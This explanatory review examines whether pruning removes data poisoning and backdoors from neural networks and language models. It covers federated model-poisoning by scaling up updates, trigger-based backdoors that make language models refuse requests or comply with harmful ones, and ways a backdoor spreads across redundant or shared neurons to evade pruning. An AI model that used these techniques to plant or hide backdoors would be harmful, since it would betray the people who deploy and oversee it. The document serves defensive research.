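# Pruning a trained model to remove data poisoning, and the assumption that poisoning affects few weights

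## Data poisoning, pruning, and the assumption that links them

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Pruning means removing parts of a trained model or setting them to zero. Engineers used it to make models smaller, and security researchers later adopted it as a defence against poisoning. If the poisoning changed only certain parts of the model, deleting those parts should undo the damage.

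This approach depends on that condition. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) states it in general form, saying that most of a model's weights hold the original task and that poisoning affects only a small portion of them. The meaning of that claim depends on what a weight is, how poisoning changes one, and what pruning removes.

### How a network learns

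A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as the name of the thing in the image. It computes the output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network is made of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Many networks replace a negative sum with zero, so a neuron can output zero for one input and a large number for another. This output, called the neuron's activation, passes to the next layer. A neuron with little or no activation on ordinary inputs is dormant.

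McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. These pass through two layers of 200 neurons, and then ten output neurons each score one digit. Every neuron receives all the numbers from the layer before and has a weight for each, plus a constant. Counting the constants as weights, the first layer has 200 × 785 weights, the second 200 × 201 and the last 10 × 201. The total is 199,210, while large language models have billions.

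Training sets these numbers, which start out random. The training program feeds the network some examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody assigns particular weights to particular tasks, so there is no record of which of the 199,210 numbers the network uses to recognise a 7, or which it uses for anything an attacker taught it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to adapt a model to a new purpose, or to repair one after an attack or pruning.

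### Poisoning that breaks a model and poisoning that hides in it

Some attackers simply want the model to fail. In one experiment, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues let one participant in thirty shuffle the labels on its training images and amplify its influence on the result. Accuracy at reading digits fell from 96.5% to 15.9%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The survey calls such attacks untargeted. They do great harm, but anyone who tests the model will notice.

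A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be any pattern, word, phrase or style the attacker chooses. The survey's example is a face recognition system that controls the door of a house. An attacker poisons the training data so that the system admits anybody wearing a polka-dot bow but works normally for everyone else. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training examples, gives those examples the desired label, and mixes them with ordinary examples so that the model learns both the normal task and the backdoor.

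A backdoored model's clean accuracy is its accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. When Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues used a single black pixel as the trigger on the digit task, the attack success rate reached 100% and clean accuracy was 97.4%, slightly higher than without the attack, so an owner who checked only ordinary images would have found nothing wrong. Other backdoors are easier to notice. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a trigger of four white corner pixels worked 99% of the time, but clean accuracy dropped from 83.5% to 41.3%.

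Anyone evaluating a defence has to report both numbers, because wrecking the model also lowers the attack success rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also distinguishes the two kinds of harm. For predictive systems such as classifiers, it lists data poisoning under violations of availability and backdoor poisoning under violations of integrity.

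### A round of federated learning

The survey's assumption comes from federated learning, where poisoning is unusually hard to prevent. Many participants, called clients, train one shared model without handing over their data. Clients can be phones, hospitals or banks. A server coordinates them and holds the shared version of the model, called the global model.

As McMahan and colleagues describe it, the server starts each round by picking some of the clients at random and sending them the current global model. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the trained model, but not the data. The server then averages the copies weight by weight, counting each copy in proportion to its client's number of examples. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and a weight in the global model is 0.50. After local training, that weight is 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70 in the clients'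 copies. The server computes 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.70 and sets the weight to 0.64. It does the same for all the other weights, and the next round starts from the updated model.

*On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (Abad, Picek and colleagues, 2022) reports that data poisoning alone is not very effective in federated learning, because averaging dilutes each client's contribution. Attackers therefore scale up the changes they report. Late in training, honest clients barely change the model, so their contributions are easy to predict. If the client with 100 examples has a one-tenth share of the average and wants to move the weight from 0.50 to 1.00, it moves its own copy by ten times the difference and reports 5.50. By doing this for every weight, the attacker can replace the global model with his own. The literature calls this model poisoning, since the attacker tampers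 with the model as well as the data, but the backdoor itself still comes from poisoned examples.

The server cannot filter the training data because it never sees them. It can look for suspicious contributions, but honest clients' contributions also differ, since one person's photographs or messages are unlike the next person's. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that several statistical filters fail to detect backdoors because an attacker can hide within this variety. Some systems also encrypt the individual contributions to protect privacy, which makes them harder to check. Abad and colleagues point out that a filter that misses the attack during training cannot help afterwards.

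The server does, however, have the finished model. A post-training defence works on that model alone, so the server does not need to know which client planted the backdoor, or in which round. This also appeals to anyone outside federated learning who has a model's weights but not its history. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) assumes a defender in this position for language models, who can read and change the weights but does not have the original training data or know the exact form of the trigger.

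### What pruning removes

Pruning began as a form of compression. Trained networks usually contain parts that contribute little to the output, and removing them saves memory and computation. Smaller models are useful in federated learning because phones are slow and every round sends the model over a network. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) present pruning first as a way to save computation and communication, then as a possible security measure, and warn that it may work less well against attackers who plan for it.

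The finest form of pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the rest of the neuron in place. A coarser form removes whole neurons. In the digit network above, deleting one neuron from the first layer removes the 785 weights that feed it and the 200 that carry its output to the next layer, about half a percent of the total.

Image models mostly use convolutional layers, in which a small filter slides across the picture and detects the same pattern at every position. Each filter counts as one neuron. McMahan and colleagues also trained a network of this type, with 1,663,370 weights. A filter in its second convolutional layer has only 801 weights, but another 25,088 weights in the next layer are applied to its output and have no effect once the filter is removed. Claiming that a backdoor occupies few neurons is therefore different from claiming that it occupies few weights, although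 the literature often uses the two claims interchangeably.

Pruning a language model can also mean removing attention heads. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain these heads, which work in parallel to relate the words of a text to each other. Removing a head deletes all its weights at once.

The choice of what to prune, such as whole neurons or single weights, matters more for defence than for compression. An engineer who wants a smaller model can remove any neuron as long as accuracy holds up, but a defender has to consider what each neuron does. If one neuron responds both to the trigger and to the loop of a 9, removing it also removes something the model needs, whereas removing only some of its weights might not. Pruning single weights is more precise, but there are far more of them to search.

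### "Less is more"

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues state the assumption in a short passage on server defences headed "Less is more". They write that the knowledge of the original task will be located in most of the weights, while "the weights affected by poisoning attacks will be a small portion of them". They present this as a fact, then call it an assumption in the next sentence. They cite no measurement for it, only a defence that they take to rest on it, the federated pruning method of Wu and colleagues.

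For that method, Wu and colleagues start somewhat differently, from earlier experiments in which backdoored images activated neurons that clean images did not. Those experiments describe how neurons respond but do not measure what share of the weights the poisoning changed. Wu and colleagues also assume that more neurons support the correct labels than support the attacker's label. This is closer to the survey's wording, but a majority is a much weaker condition than "most" against "a small portion".

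The survey's claim is also broader than its source, because it covers poisoning attacks in general, while the pruning method it cites deals with backdoors. Shuffled labels push the whole network towards wrong answers, and there is no obvious reason why the damage should be concentrated in a few weights. That assumption is at least plausible for a backdoor, because the model has kept its original ability and gained one extra rule.

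The survey's own experiments do not settle the matter, because none of them involved pruning. Against backdoors on three image datasets, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues compared defences that act while training is still going on:

- robust averaging, which replaces the ordinary average with a median or discards extreme values;
- clipping, which caps the size of each client's contribution;
- clipping followed by random noise, meant to drown out the backdoor;
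- a learning-rate rule, which reverses the change to a weight when too few clients agree on its direction.

Several of these did well. With the single-pixel trigger, the learning-rate rule cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.8% at a clean accuracy of 96.2%. But we can't infer from the success of a filter on incoming contributions which weights a backdoor would have affected if it had got through. The only remark on pruning's performance is that it usually requires fine-tuning afterwards to make up for lost accuracy, which suggests that pruning tends to remove more than the poison.

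Abad and colleagues found the same gap when they reviewed the field in the same year. Only one proposal in their review used pruning, and none of the attacks had been tested against a pruning defence. They noted that nobody had yet defeated pruning in federated learning, and suggested that researchers try to do so by building backdoors into neurons that the original task also uses.

### Three claims in one

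That suggestion shows that the assumption contains more than a statement about size. A pruning defence needs three things to be true.

Concentration is the claim that poisoning affects only a small part of the model. If poisoning affects most of the weights, deleting them leaves little worth keeping. Researchers still make this claim, often as if it were settled. For example, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) states that removal methods often exploit "the fact that backdoor functionality is concentrated in a few neurons".

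Separability is the claim that a defender can remove the part of the model that carries the backdoor without removing what the original task needs. Concentration does not imply separability, because a backdoor might depend on only five neurons that the model also needs to tell a 9 from a 4. Wu and colleagues found that benign and backdoor behaviour sometimes use the same neurons, and *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) bases its choice of what to prune on components that matter a great deal to both tasks. It also reports that fine-tuning has generally worked better than pruning against backdoors. Overlap may be part of the reason, since fine-tuning can adjust a shared neuron, while pruning can only keep or delete it.

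Identifiability is the claim that a defender who does not know the trigger can find the poisoned part of the model. Even if that part is small and separate, the defender must locate it before pruning it. A layer of 64 neurons contains more than 7.6 million different groups of five, and the defender cannot test whether deleting any of them has worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger. Defenders therefore rely on indirect signs, usually dormancy. They run clean data through the model and prune the neurons that barely activate. This is harder in federated learning, because the clean data would have to come from the clients, some of whom may be attackers.

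When a pruning defence fails, the result alone rarely shows which of the claims was false. *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) gives an example from models that generate molecules. The experimenters cut the least active neurons and then fine-tuned the model on clean data. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time after they cut 10% of the neurons, 67% after 20%, and 54% after 30%. Between the 20% and 30% cuts, the share of valid molecules in ordinary use fell from 97% to 86%. Perhaps the backdoor shared its neurons with the original task, or perhaps it sat in a few separate neurons that were never dormant, so ranking neurons by activity led to the wrong cuts. A better search would fix only the second problem. Telling the two apart requires using the trigger and tracing which parts of the network respond to it, which is possible for researchers who planted the backdoor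 but not for a real defender.

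## Why poisoning might or might not be confined to few weights

### Spare capacity

The usual argument that poisoning is confined to few weights is that a network that learns a backdoor and stays as accurate on clean inputs must have had room for both. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) used this argument to propose pruning as a defence against backdoors. An earlier finding that some neurons respond only to backdoored images suggested that the backdoor occupies spare neurons. If so, a defender can delete them without reducing accuracy on clean inputs.

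Experiments on model size support the claim that backdoors need spare capacity. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) tested the same backdoor in versions of a federated model 25, 50, 100 and 200 units wide. The attack was easy at widths of 100 and 200 and harder at 25 and 50, though the narrower models were also worse at their main task. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers for image classifiers, also found large models more vulnerable.

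Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, made the argument exact for models that sort inputs into two classes. They defined a model type's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, none found in ordinary data, that it can label in any way while still labelling ordinary data correctly. They then counted only the sets that an attacker could produce by adding a trigger. A backdoor attack can succeed exactly when this count is at least one. The count is zero, for example, for certain linear classifiers whose ordinary data fill the space of possible inputs.

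But spare capacity in this sense is not a set of spare weights, as a small example shows. Take a classifier with two inputs and two weights that answers "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. In ordinary data, both inputs equal some value *a* between −1 and 1. With both weights at 1, an ordinary input scores 2*a*. An attacker picks a trigger that adds 5 to the first input and subtracts 5 from the second, and training on the poisoned data moves the weights to 3 and −1. Ordinary inputs still score 3*a* − *a* = 2*a*, while triggered inputs score 2*a* + 20 and always get a "yes".

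Poisoning changed both of this classifier's weights, even though it had room for a backdoor. If the defender deletes the second weight, triggered inputs score 3*a* + 15 and still get a "yes". If he deletes the first, they score 5 − *a*, which is also a "yes", and every ordinary answer is reversed. Setting both weights back to 1 would repair the classifier, but the defender cannot learn this from clean data, because the original and poisoned weights give every ordinary input the same score.

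Manoj and Blum proved that when the inputs of a linear classifier have many more dimensions than the ordinary data occupy, a randomly chosen direction will probably work as a trigger. A random direction involves nearly all the inputs, so the smallest overall change that makes the classifier respond to it will usually alter nearly all the weights. Spare capacity therefore explains why a backdoor can coexist with the original task, but doesn't imply that the backdoor has its own neurons or weights.

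### The majority argument

Wu and colleagues have a different reason to expect a backdoor to leave visible traces, based on their assumption that more neurons support the correct label than the attacker's. Suppose that *C* neurons support the correct label and contribute *c* each to its score, while *B* backdoor neurons contribute *b* each to the attacker's label. The attacker's label wins only if

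*B* × *b* > *C* × *c*, or equivalently *b* > (*C* / *B*) × *c*.

If the backdoor neurons are in the minority, *C* / *B* is greater than 1, and each one must contribute more than a normal neuron. A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight, so at least one of these must be unusually large. Wu and colleagues conclude that a defender can weaken the backdoor by limiting the model's inputs and removing extreme weights, even without knowing the trigger.

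For example, suppose 12 neurons support the correct label and contribute 1 each. Three backdoor neurons can outweigh them only if each contributes more than 4, which would stand out. But if the backdoor uses 24 spare neurons, each needs to contribute only slightly more than 0.5. That is less than a normal neuron contributes, so a search for extreme values would find nothing.

Redundancy lets a backdoor spread out and leave no outliers. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, the later version of the same work, give this as the probable reason why removing extreme weights worked well on a small network but much less well on a larger one. They write that redundant backdoor neurons "can dominate through numbers". In this version they say that correct-label neurons are in the majority once the redundant neurons are removed. Pruning can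 therefore also force whatever remains of the backdoor to rely on a few extreme weights that a defender can find.

Ordinary training may favour spreading the poisoning across many weights. Developers often keep weights small by penalising the sum of their squares. If every activation is 1, three weights of 4 and 24 weights of 0.5 both contribute 12 in total, but the squares sum to 48 for the three weights and only 6 for the 24. Wu and colleagues found that a strong enough penalty on the last convolutional layer made the backdoor much harder to plant, but also made the model less accurate on its ordinary task.

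The inequality also assumes that the 12 correct-label neurons keep contributing when the trigger is present. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor could suppress neurons that clean inputs activate. If the trigger silences ten of the twelve, the remaining two contribute 2 in total, and three backdoor neurons need only a little more than 0.67 each to outweigh them. Even a small backdoor would then have no extreme weights toward the attacker's label.

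Spare capacity and the majority argument therefore support different conclusions about whether poisoning is confined to few weights. A large network has more room to keep a backdoor separate from the original task, but that room also lets the backdoor use many neurons. In a small network, the backdoor must either rely on a few strong neurons or share neurons with the task.

### How much of the network the task needs

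The 2022 survey also assumes that most of the weights carry the original task. Research on compression suggests nearly the opposite. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) note that pruning can remove more than 90% of a network's weights without harming accuracy. They hypothesise that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task on its own, from the same starting values and in no more training steps.

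To find such a subnetwork, they trained the full network, removed the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again, repeating the cycle many times. One of their networks recognized handwritten digits with 266,000 weights. It learned faster than the full network when cut to 21% of its weights, and still performed as well when cut to 3.6%, or about 9,600 weights. Across several small networks for classifying digits and photographs, the successful subnetworks had 10–20% of the original weights or fewer.

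This does not quite refute the survey, because a subnetwork that can do the task alone is not necessarily the part that does it in the full network. If ten neurons all detect the loop of a 9 and any two would be enough, all ten contribute in the full network, even though any eight could be removed. The results also come from small models, and *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still lists scalability among the open problems.

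Pruning works if the model can still do its original task without the neurons or weights that the backdoor needs. The number of weights the task uses doesn't matter in itself, though pruning would be a poor defence if the task needed most of them. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the backdoors failed only after pruning removed about two-thirds or more of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, and the classifiers still worked without them.

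A better version of the survey's claim compares how redundant a model's general abilities are with how redundant a backdoor is. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) state it as a hypothesis in *ToxScreen*, a set of roughly 800 backdoored language models. A model learns its general abilities from large and varied data, so many pathways support each one. It learns a backdoor from a narrow set of examples, which may create only a single small circuit. Pruning should then break the backdoor before doing much harm to anything else. In their tests, this prediction held for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, but failed for backdoors that make its answers strongly negative in tone.

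A backdoor can also need so few weights that pruning ruins the model's performance on its task first. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on data that was 1% poisoned, then repeatedly pruned the smallest weights, using Frankle and Carbin's method. Task accuracy and the backdoor both survived until they had removed about 90% of the weights. Beyond 99%, task accuracy collapsed before the backdoor did. In one network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was still 94.49% when clean accuracy had fallen to 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

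The experiment by Chen and colleagues is strong evidence that a backdoor can fit into a tiny fraction of a network's weights, but it counts against pruning the smallest weights first as a defense. Chen and colleagues assumed a defender without clean data, so they retrained the network on the poisoned data between cuts, and the backdoor could have moved into the remaining weights. The experiment therefore shows how few weights a backdoor needs, which may be far fewer than it used in the original model.

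### Neurons that represent several things

Even a small backdoor may be inseparable from the task if the two share neurons. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which are properties of the input that a network represents, such as a loop or a straight stroke. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity across several neurons. The paper demonstrates this in small artificial networks.

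For illustration, suppose two neurons, whose outputs can be positive or negative, represent three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stroke | 1 | 0 |
| Loop | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Trigger | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Deleting neuron 1 erases the straight stroke, but the trigger is still easy to recognise from neuron 2. Deleting neuron 2 makes the trigger look exactly like the loop, so the backdoor may stop working properly, but the network can no longer recognise a loop.

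Features can share neurons with few errors as long as they rarely occur together, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls rare features natural candidates for superposition. A trigger is an extreme case because it never appears in ordinary inputs, so it can share neurons with the original task without lowering clean accuracy.

A trigger that is absent from ordinary use may be common in the training data. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review of interpretability research, reports that small models tend to give separate dimensions to the features that do most to reduce training error, while less important features share dimensions. If large models do the same, heavy poisoning might produce a more separable backdoor than light poisoning. But the review also describes a mathematical result that random starting values can make neurons respond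 to several features even when there are more neurons than features, so having enough neurons does not guarantee that a backdoor will be separable.

It is uncertain how closely these small models resemble real ones. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that real networks contain some neurons with one clear meaning and others with several. In InceptionV1, a well-known image classifier, the share with several meanings grows in the later layers, and pruning defences for image models often target a late layer.

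More direct evidence comes from a language model that Hughes and colleagues trained to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt referred to Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which were not planted triggers, also activated the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently tied the backdoor to the broader category of prominent US politicians. If it used its existing representation of that category, deleting the neurons involved could also damage what it learned about politicians.

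A single neuron can also serve both the task and the backdoor, through the strength of its response. Liu and colleagues observe that the usual activation function puts no upper limit on a neuron's output. A neuron might produce values up to 2 for ordinary loops and 10 for the trigger, and the next layer could react only to the large value. Such a neuron is never dormant, and the task needs it. Liu and colleagues also showed that an attacker who expects pruning can train both behaviours into the same neurons.

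*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) argues that a backdoor can end up sharing neurons with clean inputs even when the attacker makes no effort to arrange it. The experiments used spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and a poison that left all the training labels correct. Pruning the least active neurons until clean accuracy had dropped by four percentage points did not reliably weaken the backdoor. The paper attributes this to the poison never changing the weights directly, so that the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use. That can't be the whole reason, because ordinary data poisoning doesn't change the weights directly either, yet it sometimes produces backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. The correct labels may matter more, because they mean the trigger appears only alongside genuine features of the attacker's chosen class.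 The pruning result would also fit a backdoor that has its own neurons, if those neurons happen to be active on clean inputs.

A backdoor with neurons of its own could still be impossible to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. No efficient method can reliably pick out the backdoor neurons in those models, because it would also detect the backdoor. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor can be removed without being found when the correct labels follow certain simple mathematical patterns. The 2022 theorem also concerns backdoors planted by whoever trains the model, and the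 paper suggests that those planted through data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this strict sense.

### Poisoning without a trigger

These arguments all concern backdoors. The survey's assumption also covers attacks such as label flipping, which change the model's answers to ordinary inputs, so there is no reason to expect their effects to be concentrated in unused parts of the network.

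Suppose the attacker reverses every training label for the two-weight classifier above. Training then changes both weights from 1 to −1, so an ordinary input scores −2*a* instead of 2*a*. Deleting either weight leaves a score of −*a*, which is still wrong. Pruning can remove a rule the attacker added, but here the attacker overwrote the original rule, and deleting weights cannot restore it. Looking for dormant neurons won't help either, because ordinary inputs activate the neurons that now give wrong answers.

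Flipping only a few labels might affect few weights, because a large network can memorise the wrong labels as exceptions and keep the general rule. But then the poison does little harm beyond the memorised examples. The more it changes the model's answers to ordinary inputs, the less reason there is to expect it to be confined to few weights.

Some attacks fall between the two cases. Hughes and colleagues trained language models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, without adding a special word or phrase to the prompts. This is a backdoor in that it depends on the input, but its trigger is a subject that ordinary users ask about. A model has to recognise references to Musk to answer those questions, so a defender who deleted the neurons used for this would remove that ability along with the poison.

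## Measurements of where poisoning sits in a network

To find where a backdoor is in a network, researchers can record which neurons respond to the trigger, or remove parts of the model and see whether the backdoor still works. They can also write a backdoor into a few weights by hand to see how small one can be. These methods measure different things, so a low count of neurons or weights from one does not guarantee a low count from another.

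### Neurons that respond to the trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) found that some neurons, later called backdoor neurons, respond only to triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues found them in two other networks. One recognised faces, and a particular pair of sunglasses made it identify any wearer as a person the attacker had chosen. The other recognised spoken digits, and a pattern of background noise made it answer with the next digit up. They averaged each neuron's activation over clean inputs and over triggered ones, and found a group of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the face network that were active only when the sunglasses were present.

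This measurement of activation in one layer shows that some neurons react to the trigger, but a neuron can react without influencing the output. Silence on clean data does not identify a backdoor neuron either, because other neurons in the same networks stayed silent on both clean and triggered inputs. Liu and colleagues found causal evidence by pruning the dormant neurons, after which the backdoors weakened or stopped working.

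Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, defined a backdoor neuron causally, as one whose removal brings the model's answers to triggered images closer to the true labels by more than a set threshold. A defender can't measure this without the trigger, so the researchers looked for a statistic that identifies the same neurons.

Their statistic uses the pre-activation, which is a neuron's sum before the network replaces negative values with zero. In most neurons, the pre-activations form a single bell curve that hardly changes when the trigger is present. In a backdoor neuron, the trigger shifts them, so a mixture of clean and poisoned images produces two humps. A defender who has only clean images cannot see the second hump, but the network may have kept a record of it. Many image models contain batch normalisation layers, which store the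 mean and standard deviation of each neuron's sums during training, when the poisoned images were still in the mix. Zheng and colleagues compare the stored values with those from clean images, using a standard measure of how far apart two bell curves are:

*D* = ln(*s* / *σ*) + (*σ*² + (*μ* − *m*)²) / (2*s*²) − ½

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and *m* and *s* are the stored mean and standard deviation. *D* is zero when the two pairs match. Suppose a neuron has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and the trigger raises the mean to 6. If 10% of the training images were poisoned, the stored mean is 0.6, the stored standard deviation is about 2.06, and *D* is about 0.38. If only 1% were poisoned, *D* is about 0.02. *D* therefore falls quickly as poisoning becomes rarer. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data by default.

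Zheng and colleagues flag a neuron when its *D* is more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer, or four on a larger dataset. This rule can never flag many neurons, because in any set of numbers at most one in ten can be more than three standard deviations above the average, and at most one in 17 more than four. In a layer of 64 neurons, the limit is six at the lower threshold and three at the higher one. Since the method ensures that few neurons are flagged, the evidence for concentration comes from the effect of removing them.

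Zheng and colleagues tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 that had each worked more than 93% of the time. Pruning the flagged neurons cut the success rates to between 0.6% and 7.0%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, six of seven attacks fell to 1.6% or less. The seventh, which used reflections as triggers, still worked 23.8% of the time. They suggest that clean and triggered activations may lie closer together in this attack, which would make its neurons harder to pick out.

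In *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They split its internal representation of an image into contributions from its components, and found that the affected components also varied with the backdoor attack.

### How small a backdoor can be

An attacker who edits the weights directly can put a backdoor in a very small part of a network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a path one neuron wide through VGG-16, an image classifier whose convolutional layers have between 64 and 512 neurons each. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked every time, and clean accuracy fell by 0.02%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the attack success rate was above 99% and the loss of accuracy was below 1%.

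In *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, Fang and Chen (2023) had malicious clients alter a small share of the weights in their copies of the model, choosing those that mattered least to the ordinary task. They report that altering 1% was usually enough for their attack.

The attacks by Qi and colleagues and by Fang and Chen do not show that ordinary data poisoning also uses only a few weights. Qi and colleagues did not poison any training data for the models they attacked, and they chose a narrow path because they wanted the backdoor to be small. Nothing in ordinary training keeps a backdoor small, since each step changes every weight that influenced the error on the current examples, poisoned or not. In Fang and Chen's attack, the 1% is only the share of weights altered by hand. The malicious clients then trained their copies on clean and triggered data in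 the ordinary way, which could change all the other weights too.

The share of weights that a backdoor affects can depend on how one counts them. Researchers often plant backdoors in language models with LoRA, an efficient fine-tuning method that leaves a large table of weights fixed and trains two thin tables, whose product it adds to the large one. For a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical setting trains 131,072 numbers, equal to 0.8% of the table's 16.8 million weights, but adding the product usually changes all 16.8 million. The backdoor has therefore affected either 0.8% of the table or all of it, and a defender can't tell from either figure how much to remove.

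The size of a backdoor can be measured in at least three ways: the share of weights that poisoning changed, the smallest share that could produce the behaviour alone, and the share a defender must remove to stop it. The survey's assumption is about the first measure, but pruning depends on the third. The second can be larger or smaller than the third. If ten neurons form a chain in which each passes the signal to the next, the backdoor needs all ten, but removing any one stops it. If ten interchangeable neurons each detect the trigger, any one is enough for the backdoor to work, so the defender has to remove all ten.

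Measuring the first size would require a second model, trained on the same examples in the same order but without the poison. Nearly every weight would probably differ between the two models, most of them by amounts too small to matter. Counting the changed weights would therefore be of little use without also testing which changes the backdoor needed.

### Removing attention heads from language models

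Studies of language models have looked for backdoors in attention heads and in MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) studied whole blocks and found the MLPs most important. Later work focused more on heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly heads attend to each word and found that, in backdoored models, the top 1% of heads attended far more to the trigger than to other words. This again measures how the heads respond, not whether the backdoor would survive without them.

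Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Backdoor Attribution*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, language models with about seven billion weights each, on 1,000 examples, 10% of which were poisoned. One backdoor made the models mislabel news stories, another made them refuse every request, and a third made them comply with harmful requests.

They recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts, then inserted it while the model processed a clean prompt. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the attacker's answer. They then switched off the top-ranked heads on triggered prompts and measured the attack success rate again.

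According to the abstract, removing about 3% of heads cuts the attack success rate by more than 90%, but this happened in only two of the six cases. With 32 heads removed from Llama 2, the rate fell from 100% to 9.7% for mislabelled news and from 75.8% to 3.5% for harmful requests. In the other four cases, the backdoor still worked 30.7% to 90.6% of the time. One head in Llama 2 could raise the probability of each word of the planted refusal by about 20 percentage points, yet removing that model's top 16 heads barely affected the refusal backdoor, which still worked 98.4% of the time. Evidently, other heads can also produce the attacker's answer.

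Even these figures can be too favourable. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the experiment with the refusal backdoor. With 32 heads removed, Llama 2 gave the exact planted refusal to 65% of new triggered prompts, but most of its other answers were refusals in slightly different words. When these were counted too, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time. Removing heads also made both models give more wrong answers to ordinary prompts and start refusing harmless requests. In Qwen 2.5, this decline started after only two heads were removed. The post found no number of heads whose removal weakened the backdoor without this damage.

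*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a much larger effect from single heads than *Backdoor Attribution*, where removing the top head alone lowered the attack success rate by at most 15 percentage points. *Backdoor Collapse* made one head at a time attend equally to all words. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this lowered the attack success rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. The two experiments disabled heads in different ways, which may explain some of the gap. *Backdoor Collapse* also found that adding new backdoors to a model that already had one shifted the critical layers from layer 18 to layer 4, so a defender can't assume that backdoors are always in the same part of a model.

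### Removing neurons from language models

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that a defender can remove a backdoor by switching off very few neurons. They attached an on-off switch to each neuron, including the units inside attention heads, and trained the switches while leaving the weights fixed. The training rewarded normal answers to both clean and triggered prompts, and penalised each neuron switched off. The table shows the results on prompts from datasets not used to plant the backdoors. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

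| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refuses requests | 0.42% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gives harmful answers | 0.13% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mislabels news | 0.14% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Refuses requests | 0.18% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Gives harmful answers | 0.13% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
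| Qwen 3 8B | Mislabels news | 0.08% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

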